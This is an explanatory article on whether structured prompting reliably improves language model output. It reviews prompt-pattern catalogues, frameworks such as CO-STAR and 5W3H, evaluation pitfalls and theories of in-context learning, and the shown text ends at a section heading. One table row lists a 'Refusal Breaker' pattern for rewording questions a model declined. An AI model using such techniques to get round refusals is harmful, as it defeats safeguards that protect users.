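# Prompt patterns and prompt engineering: does structured prompting reliably improve the output of language models?

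## What a prompt is, and what it would mean for one to work reliably

Prompt engineering is the practice of wording and arranging the text given to a language model to improve its output. A language model is a program that continues text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The prompt is all the text the model has before it answers, including instructions, background and examples as well as the question itself. Over the past few years, researchers, AI companies and practitioners have proposed dozens of techniques for writing prompts, along with catalogues of prompt patterns, which are reusable phrasings for recurring purposes such as giving the model a role to play. Whether these techniques work is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it looks, partly because the same prompt can produce different answers each time it is run.

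### From prompt to output

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, the units in which a model handles text. Google's *Content generation parameters* puts a token at about four characters, so 100 tokens make roughly 60 to 80 words. The model uses the whole sequence so far to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The system picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the computation. A 300-word answer takes about 400 to 500 of these rounds. Changing the prompt's wording can affect the answer only by shifting these probabilities, but the effect can build up because each token picked becomes part of the text used to compute the next.

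Sampling means picking a token according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature T, the system in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, which after rescaling gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At temperature 0, the system always picks the most probable token. At any temperature above zero, two runs of the same prompt can differ because chance affects which tokens are picked.

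Even at temperature 0, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which came up 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

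The cause is the way busy servers do arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change that order. A difference in the last digits can then change which of two closely matched tokens scores higher. When Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

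Developers can no longer set the temperature on several current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting from their requests, and according to Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model ignores any value a developer supplies. Anyone testing a prompt on these models has to accept some randomness in the output and run the prompt many times.

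### The parts of a prompt

Take an online shoe shop that wants a model to sort requests for returns. A customer writes: "My boots came on 3 March. I tried them on today, 4 April, and they're too small. Can I send them back?" A plain prompt might consist of that message and the words "Should we accept this return?" A structured prompt for the same job could look like this:

| Part | Text in the example |
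|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's messages | You sort return requests for an online shoe shop. |
| Instruction | Decide whether the shop should accept the return described below. |
| Context | The shop takes shoes back up to 30 days after delivery. |
| Example | "Delivered 1 May, today is 10 May, wrong colour." Decision: ACCEPT |
| Question | The customer's message about the boots |
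| Output format | Reply with one word, ACCEPT or REFUSE. |

This prompt would be zero-shot without the example row, and few-shot with a few solved cases in that row. Chain-of-thought prompting would add a request to count the days since delivery before deciding, or a solved case that shows the counting. (The count here is 32 days, so the right answer is REFUSE.) A prompt framework is a fixed list of such parts, often named by an acronym.

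The structured prompt will probably do better than the plain one, but that wouldn't show that structure helps, because only the structured prompt contains the 30-day rule. A single untidy sentence that mentioned the rule might do just as well. Published advice often confuses added information with better structure. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* (2025) compares a vague request for a Mediterranean meal plan with a specific one that says the plan is for managing pre-diabetes, sets 1,800 calories a day and asks for nutritional breakdowns. The specific request will surely get a more useful plan for someone with pre-diabetes, but it asks for a different plan, so the comparison isn't evidence of what wording or layout can do once the writer has decided what to ask for.

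### Examples in place of training

The practice took off with GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020. Until then, developers had usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the model unchanged and put the task in the prompt. They tried each task with an instruction and no examples, with one example, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The best fine-tuned model in their comparison that, like GPT-3, answered without looking anything up scored 60.5%.

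Those scores are now out of date, but the same paper shows most of the difficulties that later work on prompting ran into. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending to a passage, examples made almost no difference (78.9% with none, 79.3% with several). On LAMBADA, where it must supply the last word of a passage, one example lowered GPT-3's score from 76.2% to 72.5%, while several raised it to 86.4%. On the same task, several examples cut the performance of the smallest model in the study by almost 20%. Brown and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the gain. Without examples, the prompt doesn't specify that the answer must be a single word that ends the sentence, so the model spreads probability over other reasonable continuations. A series of fill-in-the-blank examples removes the ambiguity. If that is right, the ten-point gain came from clarifying the task rather than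 from the model getting better at understanding the passages.

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the success of this kind of learning to the quality of the prompt and the abilities of the model. Much of the research on prompting is an attempt to separate the effects of the two. Meanwhile, companies taught their staff to write prompts, and "prompt engineer" became a job title, though it has since become less common.

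### Reasoning models and effort settings

Some models now do part of the prompt writer's work. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before answering, even if the prompt doesn't ask it to. According to OpenAI's developer guide, such a model produces from a few hundred to tens of thousands of "reasoning tokens", depending on the problem. Developers who call the model from their own software don't see these tokens but pay for them as output. In the shoe shop example, the writer might have had to ask an older model to count the days, but a reasoning model will normally do so anyway.

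How much a model reasons depends largely on an effort setting outside the prompt. OpenAI's settings run from "none" to "max", although individual models support only some of them. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five levels, from "low" to "max", and describes the setting as a signal to the model rather than a strict budget, so Claude still thinks about a hard problem at low effort, but less than it would at higher levels.

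A model's effort setting can override the prompt. Claude Fable 5.1 usually complied with a line such as "answer directly without deliberating". In Anthropic's tests, such lines did not stop its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, from thinking at medium effort or above, and the company now tells developers to delete them and lower the effort instead. However, effort barely changes the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies, so Anthropic advises developers to control length through the prompt.

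The effort setting complicates any comparison of prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, so a researcher who sends both models the same prompt without adjusting the setting has varied both the model and the effort level.

### Benchmarks and accuracy

Most of the evidence on prompting consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and accuracy is the share the model gets right. If a prompt raises accuracy from 70% to 73%, the model answers three more questions in every hundred correctly.

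A benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing the marking rule. Some benchmarks require free-text answers to match the answer key exactly. If the key for Feynman's birthplace reads "Queens, New York", an exact-match rule marks "New York City" wrong, even though it is true. A prompt that gets answers into the expected form will raise the score without adding to the model's knowledge. Sometimes that is just what the user needs (the shop's software can act on the word REFUSE but not on three sympathetic paragraphs), but it is not the same as better judgement. Benchmark questions can also appear in a model's training data, so the score may partly measure memory. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps from GPT-3's training text, but missed some because of a bug and could not afford to train the model again.

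Chance also affects scores. If two prompts would each get 70% of all possible questions right, and each is tested on a separate random sample of 200 questions, the gap between their scores will have a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points. A reported gain of three points on a test of that size could easily be due to chance. Running both prompts on the same questions reduces the uncertainty, and so does using more questions.

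### Five tests of a reliable improvement

To say that a technique reliably improves output is to make several claims, and a technique can pass on one and fail on another.

A reliable technique should beat a fair baseline, which is the plain prompt a researcher compares it with. The comparison is fair if both prompts carry the same information, ask for the same form of answer, run at the same effort setting and are written with the same care. A researcher who tries twenty wordings of a new technique and compares the best one with a first draft of the plain prompt has measured the benefit of trying twenty wordings. One safeguard is to choose the wording on one set of questions and score it on another. Brown and colleagues did this, where separate sets existed, when they chose how many examples to use.

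The gain should also hold over repeated runs, and average accuracy can hide how much the answers vary between runs. One prompt might sort nine of a shop's ten customer messages correctly every time and always fail on the tenth, while another sorts each of the ten correctly nine times out of ten. Both have an accuracy of 90%. The shop could find and fix the first prompt's single bad case, but it could not trust any individual answer from the second.

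A third requirement is that the gain persist when the prompt is reworded. "Decide whether the shop should accept the return" and "Say whether we should take these shoes back" ask for the same thing. Prompt sensitivity is how much the output or score changes when one replaces the other, or when the 30-day rule moves from above the question to below it. If a technique's advantage disappears under changes like these, it depended on the exact prompt tested, and readers who apply the technique in their own words have no reason to expect the benefit.

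The fourth test, transfer, is how much of the gain remains on another task or model. The LAMBADA examples were an early failure to transfer, since they helped the largest GPT-3 model and hurt the smallest. Transfer matters more as new models replace old ones faster. Anthropic tells developers to retest effort levels on Claude Fable 5.2 rather than carry over what worked on Claude Fable 5.1, and the same caution probably applies to prompts.

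Finally, the gain has to justify the added cost and delay. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. A template that adds 500 tokens to a prompt therefore costs an extra $4 per thousand requests. A prompt that leads the model to produce 5,000 more reasoning tokens costs an extra $200 per thousand requests and makes every customer wait longer. Lengthening a prompt is therefore cheap compared with making the model write more. Two extra points of accuracy might be worth $200 in a medical setting but not for sorting boots.

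Some kinds of evidence address these tests better than others. Sample outputs published by a technique's inventors show that it can work at least once, but they usually lack a baseline. Theoretical work can explain why wording or written steps should matter, given assumptions that real models may not meet. Controlled experiments vary the prompt while holding the model, questions and settings fixed, so they provide the best evidence on baselines, repeated runs and rewording. Their results apply only to the models tested, however, and those on models from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest. The prompts and instructions in deployed products show what companies kept when they were paying to run them, though a company that changes its prompt has often changed its model around the same time. Studies of people writing prompts test whether someone with no special training gets the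 gain that a researcher got, which benchmarks do not measure.

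## Catalogues of prompt patterns and the evidence their authors offered

Much of the advice about prompting comes from catalogues, which give each technique a name, a description and usually a sample prompt. The supporting evidence ranges from single conversations with ChatGPT to experiments with thousands of outputs.

### A format borrowed from software

*A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* (White, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 prompt patterns in a format taken from software engineering. A software design pattern describes a recurring problem and a general solution that programmers adapt to their own programs. White and colleagues regard prompts as a form of programming, and they expected the same format to help people share what they had learned from using ChatGPT.

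Each entry has a name and a category, followed by five parts. The intent is what the user wants to achieve, and the motivation is why an offhand prompt might fall short. The structure lists the ideas the prompt must convey, the example puts them into words, and the consequences are the pattern's advantages and drawbacks.

Software pattern catalogues usually show a pattern's structure as a diagram. White and colleagues considered a formal grammar for prompts, but rejected it because people can word one idea in many ways and many readers are not programmers. They chose short statements that users put into their own words. This assumes that a pattern still works after rewording, yet in their entry on Flipped Interaction they warn that users may have to experiment with the exact phrasing.

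Their text counts five categories, but their table has six:

| Category | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Input semantics | Meta Language Creation (define a shorthand for later prompts) |
| Output customisation | Output Automater (write a script that carries out the recommended steps); Persona (answer in a role); Visualization Generator (write input for a drawing tool); Recipe (complete a half-known list of steps); Template (fill in a fixed layout) |
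| Error identification | Fact Check List (list the facts a user should verify); Reflection (explain the reasoning behind an answer) |
| Prompt improvement | Question Refinement (suggest a better question); Alternative Approaches (offer other ways to do a task); Cognitive Verifier (ask smaller questions and combine the answers); Refusal Breaker (reword a question that the model declined) |
| Interaction | Flipped Interaction (the model asks the questions); Game Play (run a game on a topic); Infinite Generation (keep producing outputs until told to stop) |
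| Context control | Context Manager (say what to consider or ignore) |

Some of these patterns are dated. The Visualization Generator worked around ChatGPT's inability to draw, and the Output Automater saved users from copying code into several files by hand, a task coding agents now do for them. White and colleagues wrote that better models would probably make some patterns unnecessary.

### Three patterns in full

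White and colleagues describe the Persona pattern as a way to get output from a particular point of view. They reason that users may not know which details matter but often know what kind of expert they would ask. The pattern has two statements, which tell the model to act as persona X and to provide the outputs that X would create. Their example begins "From now on, act as a security reviewer" and then asks for close attention to the security of any code in the conversation. The second request alone might produce most of the effect, since "check this code for security problems" is much the same request. Later experiments on persona prompts tried to separate the two. White and colleagues also note that ChatGPT makes things up when it acts as a machine. If a user tells it to act as a Linux terminal and types the command that lists files, it lists files that don't exist.

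In the Flipped Interaction pattern, the model questions the user. White and colleagues reason that the model may be better than the user at identifying what information a task requires. The prompt should state the goal and when the questions should stop, and can also set how many questions come at a time. In their example, the user tells ChatGPT to "ask me questions to deploy a Python application to AWS", Amazon's cloud service, and to write the deployment script once it has enough information. The shoe shop's version might read: "Ask me one question at a time about this return until you can decide whether we should accept it. Then give your decision." A good model would ask for the delivery date and the shop's time limit. The drawback is that answering questions takes time, and White and colleagues advise users who already know their requirements to include them in the initial prompt.

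The Template pattern is for output that must follow a layout the model hasn't seen. The user says that a template will follow, explains which words are placeholders, asks the model to fill them in and keep the rest unchanged, and then supplies the template. White and colleagues used a web address with NAME and JOB in capitals, and ChatGPT replaced them with "Emily_Parker" and "Software_Engineer". For the shop, the prompt could be "Words in capitals are placeholders. Fill them in and change nothing else. Order ORDER_NUMBER: DECISION, DAYS days after delivery." A template excludes explanations the user might have wanted, and it doesn't always stop the model from adding text before or after it.

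White and colleagues offer these conversations as illustrations. They collected prompts that other people had posted online, wrote more of their own, and tried them all on ChatGPT, but they report no scores, repeated runs or measured comparisons with a plain prompt. The lack of measurement matters little for the Template pattern, because anyone can see whether the output fits the layout. It matters much more for a pattern like Cognitive Verifier, which is supposed to make answers more accurate. White and colleagues do not test their version of that pattern, relying instead on earlier research showing that models often reason better when a question is split up.

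### Sorting the research literature

Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024) built the catalogue in *The Prompt Report* from published research. They searched three databases with 44 keywords and found 4,247 separate records. People labelled a first sample of 1,661 papers, and two annotators who independently reviewed 300 of them agreed on 92%. GPT-4 then classified the rest. In a check of 100 papers, 89% of those GPT-4 accepted belonged in the review, but it missed a quarter of the papers that belonged. Schulhoff and colleagues drew 58 text-based techniques, grouped into six families, from the final set of 1,565 papers.

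The decision about the boots illustrates each family. Zero-shot techniques change only the instructions, for instance by telling the model to read the question again. Few-shot techniques concern which solved returns to include and in what order. In thought generation, the model writes out the count of days, as in chain-of-thought prompting. Decomposition splits the problem into separate questions (when did the boots arrive, what is the limit, has it passed?) and feeds each answer into the next. Ensembling collects several decisions and combines them, often by majority vote. In self-criticism, the model checks its decision and may revise it.

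This catalogue is useful, but it could include techniques that lacked strong evidence. One criterion for including a paper was that it proposed a new technique, and the entries mostly repeat what the techniques' inventors reported. Schulhoff and colleagues also ranked techniques by how often other papers in the collection cited them, as a proxy for use. This ranking doesn't measure how well the techniques work.

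Schulhoff and colleagues ran a small test of their own, comparing six techniques on 2,800 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects. They used gpt-3.5-turbo, so the scores are out of date. Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting did best, but asking for step-by-step reasoning without examples did much worse than just asking the question. They could not explain the drop, but their marking may have contributed. They counted an answer as correct only if it appeared in a recognisable form, such as a single capital letter in brackets, and a long piece of reasoning has more ways to miss that form.

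Later guides built on surveys like this one. *The Prompt Canvas* (2024) prioritized techniques that appeared in several of the articles it reviewed, and *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) taught the six families to life scientists. Such repetition can make a technique look better established than it is, because several surveys may cite the same original experiment.

### Acronym frameworks

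Prompt frameworks are easier to remember than 58 techniques. One of the best documented is CO-STAR, which Hirdaramani, in *GovTech Singapore's Innovation Day spotlights AI projects, prompt engineering*, traces to the data science and AI team at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. GovTech's *Mastering the art of prompt engineering with Empower* (2025) defines the six parts. Filled in for the shoe shop, they might look like this:

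| Part | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Context | We take shoes back up to 30 days after delivery. This customer's boots arrived 32 days ago and are too small. |
| Objective | Write a reply that declines the return and offers 10% off another pair. |
| Style | Plain customer-service English |
| Tone | Friendly and apologetic |
| Audience | A first-time customer |
| Response | An email of no more than 100 words |

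As in the return-sorting prompt, the facts do most of the work. Style and Tone overlap so much that one of them could go.

CO-STAR spread through training and competition. *How GovTech Organised Singapore's First Live GPT-4 Prompt Engineering Tournament* (Lee, 2024) describes the live final of GovTech's first prompt-writing contest, Prompt Royale, held in November 2023. By 2025 the contest involved more than 5,000 officers from 114 agencies, according to *HTX officers put GenAI to the test at Prompt Royale 2025* (Yap, 2025). The Singapore Civil Defence Force quotes a staff officer who learned CO-STAR but prefers a rival called GCSE, whose first three parts are Goal, Context and Source.

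GovTech supports CO-STAR by comparing a short, vague prompt about climate change with a CO-STAR prompt for a non-profit organisation's newsletter. The second prompt specifies Singaporean readers, 350 words and a closing invitation to subscribe. As with Anthropic's meal plan, the two prompts ask for different things.

### Twenty-six principles and a large percentage

In *Principled Instructions Are All You Need*, Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen (2023) list 26 prompting principles and give figures for their effect. The principles include familiar advice, such as giving examples and assigning a role, and odder suggestions, such as leaving out "please", offering the model a tip and warning it of a penalty. They report that the principles improved the quality of GPT-4's responses by an average of 57.7% and their accuracy by 36.4%.

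For each principle, Bsharat and colleagues chose 20 questions and compared the original wording of each with a version that applied the principle. They collected one response to each version from each of seven models, the largest of which was GPT-4, and people compared the pairs. They do not say in the main text how many raters they used, how often the raters agreed, or whether the raters knew which response came from which prompt. A rater who knows which response is meant to be better may well favour it.

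It is also unclear what the 57.7% measures. Bsharat and colleagues define it as the percentage increase in response quality, but they also write that principle 14 "improved all questions", which suggests that the figure could be the share of questions on which raters judged the new response better. In that case it means little without the share on which they judged it worse. A figure of 57.7% would be impressive if all the other pairs were ties, but close to chance if raters preferred the old response in all of them. Results for individual principles are even less reliable. If raters chose at random in each of 20 pairs, the share favoring the new prompt would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

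The published examples show a more basic problem with the baseline. One plain prompt asks for a short paragraph on climate change. The "principled" version also asks for differing viewpoints, and GPT-4 includes the argument that human influence may not be so significant. Bsharat and colleagues present this as an improvement, although a reader who wanted a summary of the science might well disagree. Another example asks whether "If you have work, just start working" is helpful advice, and GPT-4 first answers "helpful". After seeing three solved cases, one of which labels a similarly blunt tip "Not Helpful", it changes its answer, and Bsharat and colleagues count the change as a gain in correctness. The solved cases added useful information about what the questioner thought of blunt advice, but they did not ask the question in a better way.

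In one of the more convincing examples, LLaMA-2-13B, a small model by today's standards, got a derivative wrong when asked directly but right when the prompt included "let's think step by step". With only one response to each prompt, even this might have been luck. In the study, raters often liked the responses to the longer prompts, but the percentages are not a sound estimate of the effect of any of the 26 principles on the response to a fixed request. All seven models are now obsolete.

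### Controlled tests of whole frameworks

More recent experiments have tested complete frameworks. In *Less Back-and-Forth*, Ghosh (2026) compared three kinds of prompt: a short "raw" request, a version rewritten with a checklist (role or rules, context, answer format), and a prompt that told the model to ask clarifying questions first, which is White and colleagues' Flipped Interaction. Ghosh ran each kind twice on each of four tasks in ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, for a total of 72 trials. Outputs could score up to 8 points for task completion, correctness, following instructions and clarity.

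Checklist prompts scored 7.50 on average, clarifying prompts 6.67 and raw prompts 5.67. The clarifying prompts needed nearly two rounds of conversation instead of one, and their scores were erratic. ChatGPT's two coding trials with clarifying questions scored 8 and 4, and so did Claude's. Checklist prompts also used fewer tokens in total than raw prompts, an average of 683 against 962, because the answers were shorter. However, two-thirds of that difference comes from one pair of coding trials on Grok, in which the raw prompt produced 4,676 tokens of output and the checklist prompt 179.

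The prompts in Ghosh's appendix show that task content varied across the three conditions, although Ghosh writes that it stayed fixed. The raw coding prompt was "Generate code for user input," while the checklist version asked for a Python program that checks whether a string is a palindrome, ignoring spaces and letter case. Similarly, "Plan a vacation in Europe" became a seven-day trip for two with a budget, a diet and a ban on driving. Coding showed the largest gain, from 4.67 to 7.83, and its raw prompt also gave the model the least information. None of the checklist prompts assigned the model a role, so the gain is not evidence for that part of the checklist. Ghosh also acknowledges that the study used no independent or blind raters. The result is good evidence that people should specify what they want, but only weak evidence for any particular way of arranging a prompt.

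A larger set of experiments concerns 5W3H, a framework that asks what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much and how it should feel. Its author, Gang Peng, works for the company that runs a tool for writing such prompts. In *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Peng gave 60 tasks to three Chinese models and used one of them, DeepSeek-V3, to judge the outputs in place of users. On a five-point scale of how well the output served the user's likely purpose, 5W3H prompts written out in prose averaged 4.61 and one-sentence prompts 4.34. The 5W3H prompts scored about 0.9 standard deviations higher for business analysis, a large gain, but about half a standard deviation lower for travel planning. Peng attributes the travel result to such requests leaving less for the model to guess.

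The plain prompts scored higher on five more common measures combined, including overall quality. Peng attributes this to their high marks for obeying constraints, which are easy to earn when a prompt contains none. A follow-up with 2,160 outputs, *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (2026), makes the same argument. The argument is reasonable, but the verdict on 5W3H still depended on a measure that Peng introduced.

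The third study used only that measure. Peng (2026), in *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, compared 5W3H with CO-STAR and with RISEN (role, instructions, steps, end goal, narrowing), a framework that circulates in practitioners' guides and for which Peng found no formal academic source. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded, and DeepSeek-V3 again scored the outputs, 3,240 in all. The last column below averages Peng's English results over the three models:

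| Prompt | Mean score out of 5, three languages | English only |
|---|---|---|
| One plain sentence | 4.46 | 4.50 |
| 5W3H as raw data (JSON) | 4.14 | 3.11 |
| 5W3H written by hand | 4.68 | 4.25 |
| 5W3H expanded by AI | 4.93 | 4.97 |
| CO-STAR | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| RISEN | 4.98 | 4.99 |

Peng concludes that the improvement comes from structure itself, not from any one framework. The near-tie between the last three rows fits that view, although, as Peng points out, scores this close to the maximum leave little room for differences. The handwritten 5W3H prompts fit it less well. In English they scored below the plain sentence on all three models, despite having the same eight-part structure as the AI-expanded version. Language may be part of the reason, since Peng specifies that the AI-expanded, CO-STAR and RISEN prompts were in the language of the test but doesn't mention the handwritten ones.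 Either way, a framework's headings did not guarantee a gain. Extra detail could also lower scores. In Japanese, GPT-4o scored 4.60 with the AI-expanded prompts and 4.95 with the plain ones.

The benefit was also much smaller for models that did well without it. Moving from the plain sentence to AI-expanded 5W3H raised Gemini's average by 1.01 points but Claude's by only 0.22. Claude had started at 4.78, near the top of the scale, so the scores don't show whether it gained less because stronger models need less help or because it had little room to improve.

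Frameworks may also behave differently inside a real product's prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested STAR (situation, task, action, result) on a single puzzle with Claude Sonnet 4.6. As a short prompt, STAR led to the right answer in all 20 runs. The other two conditions placed the same four steps inside the long system prompt of an interview-coaching product, and the paper concludes that the added complexity weakened their effect. All three conditions included STAR, so the experiment does not show whether it works better than a plain prompt. The temperature setting also turned off the model's extended thinking, which many users would leave on.

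### What catalogues are good for

Catalogues can still be useful, because many patterns aren't meant to make a model more accurate. A beginner who has only typed questions into ChatGPT may not realise that it can ask the questions instead, and could learn this from a catalogue in a minute. In GovInsider's *Can a prompting competition unlock public sector AI literacy?*, an officer at Singapore's housing board says that after training that included CO-STAR, he uses AI for more complex tasks, including some he would not have attempted before. That is a real benefit, though his account is evidence of his confidence and not of the quality of the results.

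Catalogues also give people a shared vocabulary. "Use a flipped interaction" is quicker than a paragraph of explanation, and researchers need stable names to test the same thing. The meanings of these names are not very stable yet. White and colleagues describe Reflection as a search for errors in their overview, but their entry for it asks the model to explain its reasoning. In Peng's comparison of frameworks, the N in RISEN stands for "narrowing" in the text and "nuances" in a figure. Schulhoff and colleagues, who defined 33 terms to reduce this confusion, discourage calling background information "context", the first word in CO-STAR, because the word has too many other meanings.

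Prompt patterns are only partly comparable to software patterns. A programmer can read the code that results from a design pattern and trace what it will do, but a prompt writer has to run the prompt, probably many times, and again when the model changes. A technique's inclusion in a long list, however carefully sorted, is therefore not evidence that it works. Schulhoff and colleagues tested only six of their 58 techniques, and one of the six did worse than using no technique.

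The best argument for frameworks is that they make requests more complete. An empty space beside "Audience" reminds the writer to say who will read the email, and a user who asks specifically for a palindrome checker will get one sooner. This would explain why Ghosh's checklist helped most with the vaguest request, and why CO-STAR and RISEN did equally well in Peng's tests despite their different headings. It would also mean that the headings matter little once the facts are in the prompt. Neither Ghosh nor Peng tested this by comparing a framework with an unstructured paragraph containing the same facts.

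## Theoretical accounts of why wording and written steps change the output

The catalogues rarely explain why a technique should work. Theorists have mostly pursued two explanations. Instructions and examples may help a model identify the task, and the steps a model writes before answering may let it do calculations it otherwise could not. Both explanations have experimental support, though much of it comes from small or old models.

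### Prompting as inference about the task

GPT-3 completes the prompt "Albert Einstein was German / Mahatma Gandhi was Indian / Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples and ordinary text rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a model has to infer what kind of document the text comes from to predict the next word. In a short biography, for instance, a nationality often follows a name. When a prompt strings examples together, the model can use the same ability to infer what they have in common.

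Xie and colleagues express this as an average over everything the model might be doing. With a limited number of possible tasks, their formula becomes:

P(output | prompt) = the sum, over all tasks, of P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". The last term is the weight on each task. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the task's frequency in the training text times the probability of the prompt's words if that were the task.

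Suppose the only possible tasks after a name and "was" are to give the person's nationality and to give their occupation, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 when there are no examples. Suppose also that the probability of "Polish" after "Marie Curie was" is 0.8 under the nationality task and 0.05 under the occupation task. The weighted average is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 0.28. If "Albert Einstein was German" is added in front, and that sentence is 20 times as likely under the nationality task, the weights become 6 and 0.7, which rescale to 0.90 and 0.10. A second example of equal strength multiplies the nationality weight by 20 again.

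| Examples in the prompt | Weight on the nationality task | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Two | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The first example accounts for most of the increase in probability, and no number of examples can push it above 0.8. Examples change the weights on the tasks, but not how well the model does each task. Xie and colleagues analyse only examples, but the same arithmetic would apply to an instruction such as "Give each person's nationality", which is also far more likely to precede one kind of text than the other. The formula also fits Brown and colleagues' explanation for GPT-3's jump on LAMBADA, which was that examples made it clear that the answer had to be a single final word.

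Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows, the model's prediction becomes the best possible one for the task. The proof requires each example to provide more evidence about the task than is lost to the unnatural transitions between examples. It also assumes that the model has learned the statistics of its training text perfectly, that the text included the task, and that the text came from a hidden Markov model, a simple kind of random process whose output is much less messy than real training text.

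They then built an artificial dataset that met most of these conditions, with five hidden concepts and about 10 million tokens, and trained small models on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The models failed to learn from examples when the training data contained only one concept, or when the prompts used concepts that the training data lacked. The theory fits less well with the finding that rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, because a reasoner that treated the examples as independent evidence would reach the same conclusion in any order.

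Researchers disagree about how closely real models follow the formula. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor, even on types of function absent from their training. *AutoElicit* (2024), however, cites evidence that language models break a rule that any Bayesian learner must obey. When the order of the data carries no information, the learner's current prediction should equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing one more item. The formula is probably best read as a rough description of what prompts do, not as the procedure that models run.

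### Examples with the wrong answers

If examples mainly identify the task, some of their content may not need to be right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by giving models 16 solved examples, with either the correct labels or labels picked at random from the possible answers. They used six language models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and the models still did better than with no examples.

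Random labels are a mild test, because with only two options about half of them are right. Min and colleagues also tried examples in which every label was wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the model GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement it gained from correct examples. In classification, its performance fell by nearly 10%, but it was still better than with no examples.

Other changes to the examples lowered performance more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with sentences from unrelated text, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in three of four set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the input in the usual way. The examples evidently helped by showing what the inputs looked like and which answers were allowed. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding that both the inputs in a prompt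 and their pairing with answers carry information about the task.

A strict Bayesian might still find the result surprising, because 16 film reviews with every label reversed are good evidence that the task is to give the opposite of the true sentiment. The inference account can explain the result if reversed tasks were so rare in the training text that 16 examples could not outweigh their low starting probability, but Min and colleagues did not measure how rare they were.

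Labels may still matter in other tasks. The models in the study could probably already recognise a positive review, so correct labels added little information. But if a prompt doesn't state a shop's 30-day limit on returns, a model can learn the rule only from the labels on past returns, and wrong labels would presumably lead to wrong decisions. Bsharat and colleagues' example of blunt advice, in which labelled cases changed GPT-4's verdict, also suggests that labels can matter. The models that Min and colleagues tested are also long out of date, and OpenAI had not yet trained their version of GPT-3 to follow instructions.

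### Written steps as extra computation

The serial-computation account explains why writing out its working might help a model even when it has already identified the task. Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, the model can combine the information at one position with information from earlier positions and pass the result to the next layer. A model with 60 layers can therefore do at most 60 of these operations in sequence before it produces a token. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers.

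Each token the model writes becomes input to the first layer, so a result reached at the top layer can go through all 60 layers again. Ten written tokens allow ten further passes, each building on the one before.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. They credit Feng and colleagues (2023) with showing that written steps let transformers solve a particular arithmetic problem that they probably cannot solve otherwise, and they set out to find a general rule. It depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, n:

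| Steps written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve by doing many things in parallel |
| In proportion to log n (about 10 for a 1,000-token input) | At most slightly more; they found no concrete problem that benefits |
| In proportion to n | Also any problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input one symbol at a time |
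| In proportion to some power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

These results concern idealised transformers. The proofs of what a transformer can do with written steps assume, for example, that each attention head attends equally to the positions it selects and ignores the rest. Merrill and Sabharwal note that the number of steps in the last row would probably be impractical with a large model.

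### A theorem about shuffling cups

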